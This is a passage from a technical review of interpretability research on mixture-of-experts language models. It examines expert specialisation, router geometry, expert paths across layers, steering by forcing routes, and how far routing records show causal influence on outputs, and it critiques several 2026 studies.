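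$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j \in T} g_j\,\big(r_i \cdot E_j(x)\big).$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's exact contribution to the feature. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the positive contributions and divided each by their total.

At layer 30, the highest-weighted expert had an average weight of only 0.23. Athmaram and colleagues treated 0.42 as typical for this model, so the figure presumably varies a lot with the layer or the text. For an average active feature, the largest contributor supplied 0.51 of the total. This is evidence that features often depend mainly on one expert, but that expert can differ from feature to feature and needn't be the one the router weighted most heavily. Some of the concentration comes from picking the largest contributor separately for each feature. Even if eight equally weighted experts contributed random amounts, the largest share would usually be well above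 an eighth.

Averages over many tokens avoid that problem, because an expert has to contribute repeatedly to score well. In each of the three layers, between 85% and 93% of features had one or two experts that supplied at least a fifth of the feature's contributions on average. With 128 experts, an equal share would be less than 1%. Most pairs of experts shared almost no such features.

A language model sorted the experts at layer 30 into 11 subjects, using descriptions of up to 2,000 features per expert. Computing, mathematics and text formatting were large groups. Within computing, one expert dealt with Java and Android and another with code for web pages. This looks more like the older view that experts specialise by subject, though with narrower specialisms, and it seems to contradict RouterInterp.

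The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, against 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may have fewer topics to cover. A router could also send an expert tokens for both herbs and preprocessor directives, even if the expert adds much to the output only for the directives. Zhuo and colleagues report that most experts' features concentrate on "a few themes", but they didn't count clusters of meaning, so an expert's themes could still be unrelated. Running both tests on the same layer would show how much the findings conflict.

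### Neurons inside experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed output vector by a number that depends on the input. Herbst and colleagues found that a single neuron in an expert could often identify a concept such as a part of speech almost perfectly, while neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers did worse. The comparison may favour the experts, since they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert can cover unrelated topics even when its individual neurons are specialised, for example with one neuron for spices and another for code.

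The most detailed account of this kind is *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the routing weight and the length of its output vector, then combined the results over a set of texts. They did this in six models with nine groups of text covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each group, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then repeated the selection with new documents.

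The two selections for the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, while selections for different groups shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%. Subject therefore strongly affects which neurons matter. Part of the overlap comes from the router choosing the same experts again, but the overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than that alone would produce.

These neurons are spread unevenly over mixed experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that were important for just one group and looked for experts with more of them than expected. On average, 13–23% of experts met this criterion for a given group, and they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also tended to select these experts for text of the matching kind. The median rank correlation between an expert's share of a group's neurons and the router's preference for it ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across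 the models. Correcting for how often each expert ran reduced the correlations to 0.16–0.38.

An expert can therefore be biased towards medicine even though most of its important neurons deal with other things. This explains why routing counts show subject patterns and why researchers haven't found clean boundaries. Calling it "the medical expert" fairly describes a statistical tendency, but doesn't show that the expert did anything medical for a particular token.

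Which neurons were important also depended on the form of the text. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary prose on the same subject shared only 35% of their important neurons, averaged over four selection sizes. When new documents had the same form, the overlap was 67% for multiple-choice questions and 61% for ordinary prose. A study that uses only exam questions may therefore find experts that specialise in the question format rather than the subject.

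### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's scores, which are a matrix $P$ times a hidden state $h$. Two hidden states that are close together must therefore get similar scores:

$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|.$$

Here $\|P\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Their own bound is tighter because hidden states vary mainly along certain directions. Let $\Pi$ keep only the part of a vector that lies along those directions. Splitting the difference between the two hidden states into that part and the rest gives

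$$\|P(h_1 - h_2)\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_1-h_2)\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h_1-h_2)\|.$$

The last term is tiny if $\Pi$ covers nearly all the variation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 of 2,048 directions were enough.

The bound implies that similar hidden states get similar scores, but hidden states that are far apart can also get similar scores, because the router reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen. The measurements in five models show this. The bound therefore supports only the "sufficient" part of the claim in the paper's abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert usage.

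Similar scores also don't guarantee the same top expert. If two experts have scores of 2.00 and 1.90, a small change to 1.93 and 1.97 would reverse their order. But top choices seem fairly stable in practice. Removing the less important directions from the hidden states usually left the first-ranked expert unchanged, but it changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens. Routing may therefore look more consistent in a study of top choices than in a study of every selected expert.

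The bound would also hold for an untrained router, so it isn't evidence against specialisation. If the model gives biology texts similar hidden states, the router will tend to route them similarly, and a biology expert can emerge. Any such expert depends on how the model arranges its hidden states. Researchers don't understand this arrangement well, and it needn't follow human categories.

One experiment shows how far the two can diverge. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared which experts each solution activated. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of usage. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. Two lists of 40 experts with 30 in common would have an overlap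 of 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Solutions to the same problem by two different models had a routing overlap of about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between its repeated attempts at the same problem. So the way a model writes affects routing about as much as which problem it is solving. The comparison doesn't rule out a group of mathematics experts, since every text was a maths solution and 60% may be high compared with unrelated text.

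Routing on a prompt is an even poorer guide to routing during the answer. The researchers gave the model Ling-mini pairs of similar requests, such as explaining one idea in plain or mathematical language. Expert usage was almost identical while the model processed the two prompts in each pair. Once it began to generate answers, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, because each new token changes the hidden states that follow and two similar requests can lead to very different text.

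In gpt-oss-20b's last layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts until the answers began. The model tends to open its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that late hidden states already represent what it is about to write. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%, but it harmed prediction much more once the answers were included.

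### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that specialisation is much rarer than people assume. They grouped MMLU's exam questions into nine subjects and recorded routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer they looked for a "standing committee", experts that ranked among the top $k$ by average weight in more than 80% of subjects. From these, they kept those that best combined high rank with little variation between subjects.

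The committees they highlight have two to five experts, which together take up to 70.5% of the routing weight, a maximum reached in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's highest figure is 44%, and in many layers its committee is a single expert with about 15–20% of the weight. Different subjects also had very similar sets of top experts. In OLMoE and Qwen3, two subjects typically shared at least seven of their top eight.

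A simpler explanation for much of this overlap is that the study recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same cue for an answer, and the model then has to produce a letter from A to D, whatever the subject. The hidden states at that point are probably similar, so the routing should be similar too. The same experts could dominate there even if chemistry and law questions used completely different ones on earlier tokens.

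The study's measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, fits this explanation. It is 0 when all experts have equal weight and close to 1 when a few have nearly all of it. If the same $k$ of $E$ experts shared the weight equally for every question, the coefficient would be $1 - k/E$, or 0.938 for Qwen3. The reported average for Qwen3 is 0.947, and the averages for the other two models are similarly close to what this formula gives. So almost all the weight went to about as many experts as run for a single token. Load balancing makes such concentration unlikely across all the tokens of varied text, but it would be unsurprising at one repeated position.

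Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. Exam format therefore can't be the whole explanation, although web documents may also end in similar ways. But in the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, only 8 of the 32 committee members from the exam questions reappeared, compared with about one expected by chance. A few experts may well have a general role, but most of the exam committee seems to depend on the text. Recording routing at every token of the same questions would be a better test.

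The proposed roles for the committee are less well supported. The researchers concluded that the committee handles reasoning and grammar because words like "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated its members, while technical terms didn't consistently activate particular experts. But a word counted only if it activated the same expert in at least three subjects, so a chemical symbol could rarely qualify, even if the router consistently sent it to the same expert.

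They also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining weights.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These are very large effects for removing a few experts from one layer. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare them with the effects of masking random experts or equally heavily used ones. Rescaling alone may have caused some of the damage. The layer 2 committee had 52% of the weight, so removing it and rescaling would roughly double the weight of every other expert, and Cheng and colleagues' tests showed how badly this model can react to larger weights.

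The scores also suggest that the model lost more than its ability to reason. With the three layers masked, it got 19%, 14% and 5% of the questions it answered right, all below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the answers marked wrong may not have been sensible attempts. A weight-matched control with the same rescaling should also test whether the model still answers with a letter.

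## Following the top expert from layer to layer

If a token's top expert handles both herbs and code, naming that expert explains little about the token. But suppose the token's top expert in the next layer handles food and furniture. Each expert is ambiguous on its own, but herbs fit the pair better than code does. Building on this idea, Ye and colleagues argue that the natural unit for interpreting mixture-of-experts models is the sequence of top experts across layers, which they call a path or trajectory, rather than the single expert.

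### What the router can read

Their argument starts from the way a router computes its scores, by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. Take a hidden state of three numbers, (3, 1, 5), and a router that scores expert A by the first number and expert B by the second. The scores are 3 and 1, and they would stay the same if the third number were 500. Ye and colleagues split every hidden state $h$ in this way:

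$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0,$$

where $R$ is the router's matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions to which the router responds. The router-readable part, $h_{\text{vis}}$, lies along those directions, and the router-blind part, $h_{\text{blind}}$, is at right angles to all of them. The readable part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which is 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

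Mathematically, the blind part can't affect that layer's choice of experts. This holds for that layer only, because the selected experts process both parts and the next router responds to different directions.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top expert from each part. Probes on the readable part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's 65–75% of the time. They conclude that experts use the blind part to prepare the next router's input.

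Some of that result may arise simply because each layer adds to the hidden state and keeps what was already there, so the next router may just be using directions that the current one ignores. The blind part also gives the probe far more dimensions. And the probe predicted the current layer's top expert from the blind part about 67% of the time, although the blind part can't influence that choice, so good predictions here aren't evidence that the blind part causes the routing.

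The readable part changes so much between layers that Ye and colleagues describe it as rotating. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, found more order in this change. They aligned the readable parts of all the layers in each of four models, then fitted a single linear rule for moving from one layer to the next. This rule kept 79–90% of the predictive power of separate rules for each layer. Some of the apparent rotation therefore comes from each layer using its own coordinates. Each layer's routing is also partly predictable from the previous layer's, so the experts along a path are not independent evidence about a token.

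Ye and colleagues also report that language, token identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. Expert selections still carry information about the word itself, however. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the expert selections alone.

In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) compared the experts that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ran at matching positions in different C programs. In the first layer, the expert sets overlapped by 0.71 when the two tokens were the same and by 0.10 when they differed. By layer 20, in the middle of the model, the token mattered less but still had a large effect, with overlaps of 0.44 and 0.19, against about 0.02 for random selections.

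### Tokens that share a path

To find a token's path, Ye and colleagues list its top expert in each of several consecutive layers. They then group the tokens whose lists match exactly.

In their best-known example, they traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using texts that other language models had written for the purpose. Some colons marked a type in Python code, some introduced a list or statement, and some separated hours from minutes. The same token followed visibly different paths in these three uses.

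The example is good evidence that routing depends on context, but weaker evidence that anyone needs the whole path. Athmaram and colleagues found that the three uses had different top experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined, so the top expert in any one of those layers would usually be enough to tell the uses apart. The full path also excludes other tokens, such as ones that share an expert with clock times in one layer but not in the next.

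For the cross-language groups, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and recorded their paths through nine middle layers. One group contains "overseas" and the Chinese words 海外 and 境外, which mean much the same. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish *grasa* (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contains Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name for Lenovo. Ye and colleagues say these represent thousands of similar groups, but don't report what share of all tokens falls into such groups.

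That share could be small, because tokens rarely share a long path. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) recorded the top expert in every layer of a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, and found 6.26 million different paths among 7.18 million tokens. Since a shared path has at least two tokens, at least 74% of the tokens had a path to themselves. Grouping tokens by identical paths therefore works only over shorter runs of layers, and the length researchers choose affects how narrow the groups are.

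Other evidence supports the idea that languages share experts in the middle layers. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that steering the router towards middle-layer experts that are often active on English versions of a task improved performance in other languages by 1–2% across three models. Similar changes in other layers made performance worse.

Similar hidden states get similar router scores, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue, so "overseas" and 海外 may share a path simply because the model represents them similarly. The path need not be a separate code for meaning. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing makes routing depend less on features that the hidden states in a batch share. Language is one such feature when a training batch is mostly in one language, which might be why routing depends so little on it.

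### What the figure of 4.3 compares

Ye and colleagues wanted to check that the readable part was the source of these groups, using a method that would work on both parts, since the blind part has no expert paths. At each of the nine layers, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the tokens into 32 clusters. They then grouped tokens that stayed together in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups from each part, dropped the roughly 5% that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

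| Source of the groups | Distinct tokens per ten samples |
|---|---|
| Router-readable part | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |

The 4.3 therefore describes clusters in the readable part, not groups of tokens with identical expert paths, and it measures variety rather than how meaningful the groups are. At least 95% of the groups from all three sources passed the screening, but the blind part's groups were coherent only because they mostly repeated a single token.

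Grouping different words by function is more interesting than that, and the gap between 4.3 and 1.1 is large. Some of the variety may be superficial, since tokenisers often treat "Overseas" and "overseas" as different tokens. Comparing the result with other 32-dimensional slices of the hidden state would show whether the effect is specific to the part the router uses.

### One expert from each layer

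These paths keep only the top expert, although gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight. A nine-layer path in gpt-oss-20b therefore lists 9 of the 36 expert outputs added to the token's hidden state. Two tokens with identical paths could differ in all of the other 27. They could also use different neurons inside the experts they share, since Zhou and colleagues found that a text's subject affects which neurons matter within an expert.

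The lower-ranked experts may add little information for sorting tokens into groups. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from its path. Accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.88 in every model except OLMoE, whether the classifier used the full routing or only the top experts. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without using the routing, scored 0.91. But a list of the top experts can be enough to classify a token and still omit most of the computation on it.

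### Why a path has no probability

A soft decision tree gives each path a probability, which is the product of the shares at its forks. Multiplying routing weights along an expert path in the same way does not give the probability that the token took the path or the path's share of the output. For example, with a top weight of 0.42 in every layer, the product for a nine-layer path would be 0.0004.

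The product works in a soft tree because the leaves' outputs stay separate until the final sum. In a transformer, the selected experts in a layer add their outputs to the same hidden state before the next layer uses it. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. Expert A outputs 10 with a weight of 0.6, and expert B outputs 0 with a weight of 0.4, so the hidden state becomes 6. In the next layer, expert C squares its input and outputs 36. If the token had taken separate paths, C would have output 100 after A and 0 after B, for a weighted average of 60, but the model never computes either of those outputs.

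The next router also receives only the blended 6, so it produces a single weight for C. A path probability would need separate weights for tokens that came through A and tokens that came through B. Attention also brings in information from other tokens between expert layers. Multiplying the weights would be valid if every expert were linear and the routing weights were fixed, but even then the full sum would include paths that skip layers, because the hidden state carries over from one layer to the next.

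Gu and colleagues assign probabilities to paths by treating the top expert in each layer as a random draw from the router's softmax. This assumption is a convenience for their analysis, since their models add up the outputs of several experts. In practice they measure a path's frequency, the fraction of tokens whose top experts match it, which is well defined.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

Grouping tokens shows which ones the router treats alike, but not whether the path affects what the model writes. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues chose a few tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion, and recorded each token's top expert in every layer. They took the most common top expert in each layer as the target path.

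While the model generated text, they added a fixed bonus, usually 8, to the target expert's score in each steered layer. The target then joined the selected set, and the router chose the other seven experts as usual. As a control, they gave the same bonus to a random path of one expert per layer.

A target path of this kind may not be the path of any real token. If three tokens have the paths A-A-B, A-B-A and B-A-A, taking the most common expert at each layer gives A-A-A, which none of them followed. Religion tokens went to the same expert only 47% of the time on average, compared with 19% for generic tokens. So the experiment tests a composite of a concept's routing, not the exact paths that Ye and colleagues used to group tokens.

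In the colon test, Athmaram and colleagues took prompts ending in a Python type annotation and forced the colon onto the clock-time path over 32 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Digits rose about ninefold, from 0.087 of the output in the normal model to 0.792. The 44-fold increase they report is relative to the random path, which lowered digits to 0.018. The clock-time path made the model write digits but not sensible times, with outputs like "188108824081".

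Part of the effect arises because a model that has just written a digit is more likely to write another. Forcing only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and forcing the first four raised it to 0.60. Starting the forcing after the fourth token still gave a share of 0.41.

### A likelier word that rarely appears

For religion, Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese tokens and measured its effect on English words, so the path couldn't work just by repeating the tokens that defined it. They steered 16 middle layers on 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times more likely than under a random path, and words on a separate list became 12.4 times more likely. The effect was also larger than that of any of 30 other random paths. This is strong evidence that the choice of experts can push the model towards a topic,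 and that this works across languages.

The generated text barely changed, however. The money path made money words 3.6 times more likely than a random path did, but they made up about 1% of the text either way. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that topics don't reinforce themselves as digits do. The topic words' low probabilities may be enough to explain the result. The religion path raised the total probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83% per token, so 20 tokens of text would contain about 0.17 religion words on average. By contrast, the clock-time path raised the probability of its target digits to 46% with the same bonus at the same layers.

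Religion and money also worked best among the nine concepts. Law had a weak effect, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The nature path made nature words less likely and multiplied the odds of religion words by about five. A path built from one concept's tokens can therefore push the output towards a different concept, so its label doesn't reliably predict its effect.

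### The expert and its weight

The bonus makes the target the top expert and also raises its routing weight to about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a typical top expert. The other seven experts then share 0.04 instead of 0.58, so the forced layers almost become single-expert layers.

This extra weight has a large effect of its own. Raising the bonus from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time digits from 0.139 to 0.457. A record of the top experts would be the same at both settings, because a bonus of 6 already made the target the top expert in every forced layer.

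Athmaram and colleagues therefore tried to separate the expert's identity from its weight. They made the router include either the religion expert or a randomly chosen one, and varied the weight they gave it. Qwen3 then rescales the weights of all the selected experts, so that expert's final weight was higher than the one they had set.

| Weight set for the religion expert | Weight after rescaling | Probability of religion words, relative to the normal model | 95% interval |
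|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.45 times | 1.44–9.82 |
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.95 times | 0.49–1.81 |

Random experts didn't raise the probability of religion words above its normal level at any weight. Under full forcing, the religion path also raised that probability more than random experts matched to its own by how often they ran or by the length of their outputs. A large weight on an arbitrary expert is therefore not enough. Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the expert's identity determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size.

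The effect at normal weights is less clear. The typical top weight, 0.42, falls between the two weights the expert actually received: 0.27, where the effect had vanished, and 0.55, where it was present. Even at 0.55, the result on the separate word list was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. At layer 30, one of the layers steered here, Zhuo and colleagues' average top weight was only 0.23.

Forcing also makes the expert process tokens that the router wouldn't normally send it. The results show that these experts can move the output towards religion when they dominate a series of layers, but not that the model relies on them when it writes about religion without forcing, with seven other experts contributing and a hidden state that already represents the topic.

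### Weaker effects in other models

Athmaram and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in three other models. They first checked how many of six concepts had their own path and then measured the effect of the religion path.

| Model | Experts run per token | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
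| OLMoE | 8 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

The table gives only weak support for their claim that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Steering has almost no effect in OLMoE, where every concept has a separate path, but it has the second-largest effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has only three separate paths. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religion words were five times less likely than under a random path. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that this model's shared experts, which run for every token, may dilute the effect of any one routed expert.

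In OLMoE, the result also depends heavily on the experts' weights. The model doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, so the bonus raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. Forcing the clock-time path then left the share of digits at 0.04. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its normal level, the share rose to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. With the total kept normal, religion words were more likely than under a random path (0.30% against 0.23%), but no more likely than in the normal model (0.32%). A ratio to a random path can therefore look like a positive effect when the forced path only lowered the words' probability less than the random path did.

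### Removing an expert and borrowing real routing

To test ordinary operation, Athmaram and colleagues removed a target expert that Qwen3 had selected by itself in one layer, and compared this with removing a similar expert from outside the path. The difference in the probability of religion words was −0.09 percentage points (interval −0.43 to 0.24). For clock times, the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%, which left little room for a drop. They call the test inconclusive, and it provides little evidence about whole paths because the target experts in the other layers were still running.

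In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) avoid the unusually large weights by using router scores from real texts. They asked nine models to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. While a model read one solution, they replaced its router scores in every expert layer with scores recorded on another solution, and left the text unchanged. The swap affects all the selected experts and their weights, not only the top expert. In all nine models, it shifted the judgement more than a random change of the same size did.

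They then checked whether the inserted routing carried information about correctness. Each model read the same text twice, once with router scores from a correct step in another problem and once with scores from an incorrect step in that same problem. Only gpt-oss-20b gave reliably different judgements on average. The test could detect a difference, since replacing the hidden state itself at one layer and one token produced a difference in eight of the nine models.

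Yet the router scores did contain information about whether a step was correct. Du and colleagues trained probes on these scores in eight models, and the probes ranked an incorrect step as more suspicious than a correct one 80–88% of the time. Routing can therefore reflect whether a step is correct, and changing the routing can alter the model's judgement, even if the inserted routing doesn't give the model information about which steps are correct.

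## What routing records show about a model's behaviour

Suppose a log shows that a router picks expert 31 for 60% of medical tokens and 10% of all others. This is enough to conclude that the router treats medical text differently, but it would take several experiments to establish that expert 31 produces the model's medical answers. The table lists four claims about this hypothetical expert, from weakest to strongest.

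| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The router chose differently | Routing records for medical and other text |
| Expert 31 made a large contribution | Its weight and output vector, compared with those of the other experts that ran |
| The output depends on expert 31 | A change in the output when researchers remove its contribution, larger than for comparable experts |
| Expert 31 produces the medical behaviour | Removing it mainly harms medical answers, and restoring its contribution alone brings them back |

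The order isn't strict, since an output can depend heavily on a small contribution.

### What the records establish on their own

A routing record shows which parameters processed a token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and runs 384 of them per token, so the record rules out the other 5,760 for that token. If the record includes the routing weights, it also gives each expert's exact share of the mixture at each layer.

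An expert that didn't run for a token can still have influenced it. For example, expert 31 may have run for "insulin" earlier in the sentence, and attention can carry its output to "dose". The routing record also has to come from the run being explained. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, simulated compressing OLMoE's stored keys and values to 4 bits, which changed the experts that some tokens went to. A record from an uncompressed copy could therefore list the wrong experts. About 31% of the damage from compression came through the changed routes (23% in a repeat).

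### Following a changed route to the output

A large change in routing can have little effect by the time it reaches the output. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, measured how much of it survives. They ran the same model, with identical weights, on each question twice, once with a worked example in front of it and once without. The worked example changes both the routing and the hidden states, so they split the change in a layer's expert output into two parts:

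$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_j (g'_j - g_j)\,E_j(h)}_{\text{routing term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j g'_j\,\big(E_j(h') - E_j(h)\big)}_{\text{content term}}.$$

Here $h$ and $g_j$ are the hidden state and gate weights without the worked example, and $h'$ and $g'_j$ are the same quantities with it. The routing term keeps the hidden state fixed and changes only the gate weights.

Suppose that in the worked example the gates, which are the first stage, move 0.2 of the weight from expert 12 to expert 31. If the experts' outputs are (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0), the routing term has a length of about 0.03, because the outputs are nearly the same. The change in the weights limits the routing term to at most 0.4 here, but it is a poor guide to the term's actual size. Records of which experts ran don't show whether their outputs were this similar or very different.

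For the later stages, Caruzzo and colleagues used 200 biomedical questions and 200 maths problems. The first two rows below cover seven models and the last row covers three, on the biomedical questions.

| Stage | Size of the routing term's effect |
|---|---|
| Layer output | 8.5–13.9% of its length |
| Hidden state | 1.9–6.1% of its length |
| Final output | 3.1–4.0% of the model's top next tokens change |

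The models with the largest changes in layer output didn't always have the largest changes in hidden state. On the biomedical questions, the routing term was 13.3% of the layer output in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 12.4% in OLMoE. But Qwen3's expert layers add short vectors to a long hidden state, so the term was only 1.9% of the hidden state, compared with 5.6% in OLMoE.

Adding the recorded routing terms to every expert layer in the run without the worked example changed 40–45% as many top output tokens as the worked example did. Random vectors of the same length changed 58–74% as many as the routing terms, so much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. The content term's effect was 5.6 to 80 times that of random vectors of its own length, compared with about 1.5 to 2 times for the routing term.

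I still would not call a 3–4% change negligible. A 100-token answer would have three or four such positions, and one different word can change everything after it. The study measured only next tokens, not whole answers.

Caruzzo and colleagues also reduced the output of the shared experts in two models. With the shared experts off, the routing term's share of the hidden state rose from 2.4% to 4.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 4.0% to 7.7% in Gravity-16B-A3B. The routing terms themselves grew by 57% and 69%, because the routes with and without the worked example diverged more. A smaller hidden state explains almost none of the rise in share. Removing the shared output disturbed routing the most, adding noise of the same length disturbed it less, and replacing the output's content while keeping its size disturbed it the least.

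The study reports several exceptions:

- In the much larger Qwen3-235B, the routing term was 19–20% of the layer output, above the range for the seven main models, though only 3% of the hidden state. The 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2 showed no similar jump.
- In a model that someone had assembled by merging four separately trained networks, it was only 1.1–1.4% of the layer output. The experts probably had such similar outputs that switching between them changed little.
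- In Moonlight-16B-A3B, reducing the shared experts' output first raised the routing term's share of the hidden state, but removing them completely lowered it again. The researchers had decided in advance to stop in that case, and they left the model out of their conclusions.

Ranking the three models by the hidden-state figure also did not match their ranking by how much their outputs changed. The figure is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't replace a test of the output.

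Swapping routing between texts can have larger effects. Du and colleagues found that replacing the router scores in a single layer changed the selected experts in 35–93% of cases. Replacing the scores in every expert layer reversed 6–23% of the models' verdicts on whether a step was correct, compared with 3–11% for random changes of the same size.

### Whether the most-used experts matter most

If a router picks an expert often because that expert's work is important, removing it should do more damage than removing one the router picks less often. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 tokens per test, they took the experts that had run and ranked them by a general statistic, such as how often each one runs. They then removed the highest- and lowest-ranked experts separately and compared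 the damage to the model's prediction.

None of the four statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of the five layers tested per model. Even the routing weight at the token itself predicted it reliably only in OLMoE's last layer, and the effect was small. The tests could have missed weak relationships, but they don't support treating a popular expert as an important one.

Weight was a better guide to the size of an expert's contribution. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an expert's average weight had a rank correlation of 0.56–0.74 with how far removing the expert moved the layer's output. Part of this correlation is expected, because an expert's contribution is its weight multiplied by its output. But that movement had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the expert's effect on the model's output scores. A routing record can therefore be decent evidence for the second claim in the table and poor evidence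 for the third.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, give the two ideas separate names. A "domain expert" runs often and with a clear preference on one kind of text, while a "driver expert" has a strong effect on the output. They estimate that effect by changing an expert's router score by 1 before the softmax and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution moves.

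For a small change $\varepsilon$ in expert $i$'s score, with the selected experts unchanged, the layer's output changes by about

$$\varepsilon\, w_i\,(E_i - y).$$

An expert therefore seems unimportant if it has little weight or if its output is close to the layer's total $y$. A full unit is a large change, since it would raise a weight from 0.42 to 0.66. But it still tests the effect of giving the expert more or less weight, not of removing it.

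Experts with no clear preference accounted for most of the routing on dialogue emotions, exam questions and maths problems, while domain and driver experts made up only a small fraction. So the most-used experts were mostly not those with the largest estimated effect, although the categories depend on thresholds the researchers chose. On exam questions, domain experts tended to receive words like "hypertension" and "treaty", while driver experts received "what", "how" and "because". Expert 31 could be a domain expert in this sense even if another expert has more effect on the medical answer.

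Hu and colleagues then multiplied the chosen experts' scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives accuracy on maths problems.

| Change | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Lower domain experts | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Lower driver experts | 75.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Raise domain experts | 82.1% | 86.8% | 81.6% |
| Raise driver experts | 82.1% | 86.8% | 81.6% |

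Lowering the driver experts did the most harm on maths. On exam questions, lowering the domain experts did slightly more harm in two of the three models. The last two rows are identical to four decimal places in all three models, which is unlikely if the two groups contained different experts. It may be a copying error. Multiplying is also an odd way to raise a score, because it makes a negative score more negative.

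A larger problem is that the paper reports no test with random experts of similar weight. The losses may be partly due to any change in these models' weights harming their performance. The gains are harder to explain that way, but some are tiny, such as Qwen1.5-MoE's gain on maths, which is about six of the 1,319 questions in the full test set.

### Why removal tests can mislead

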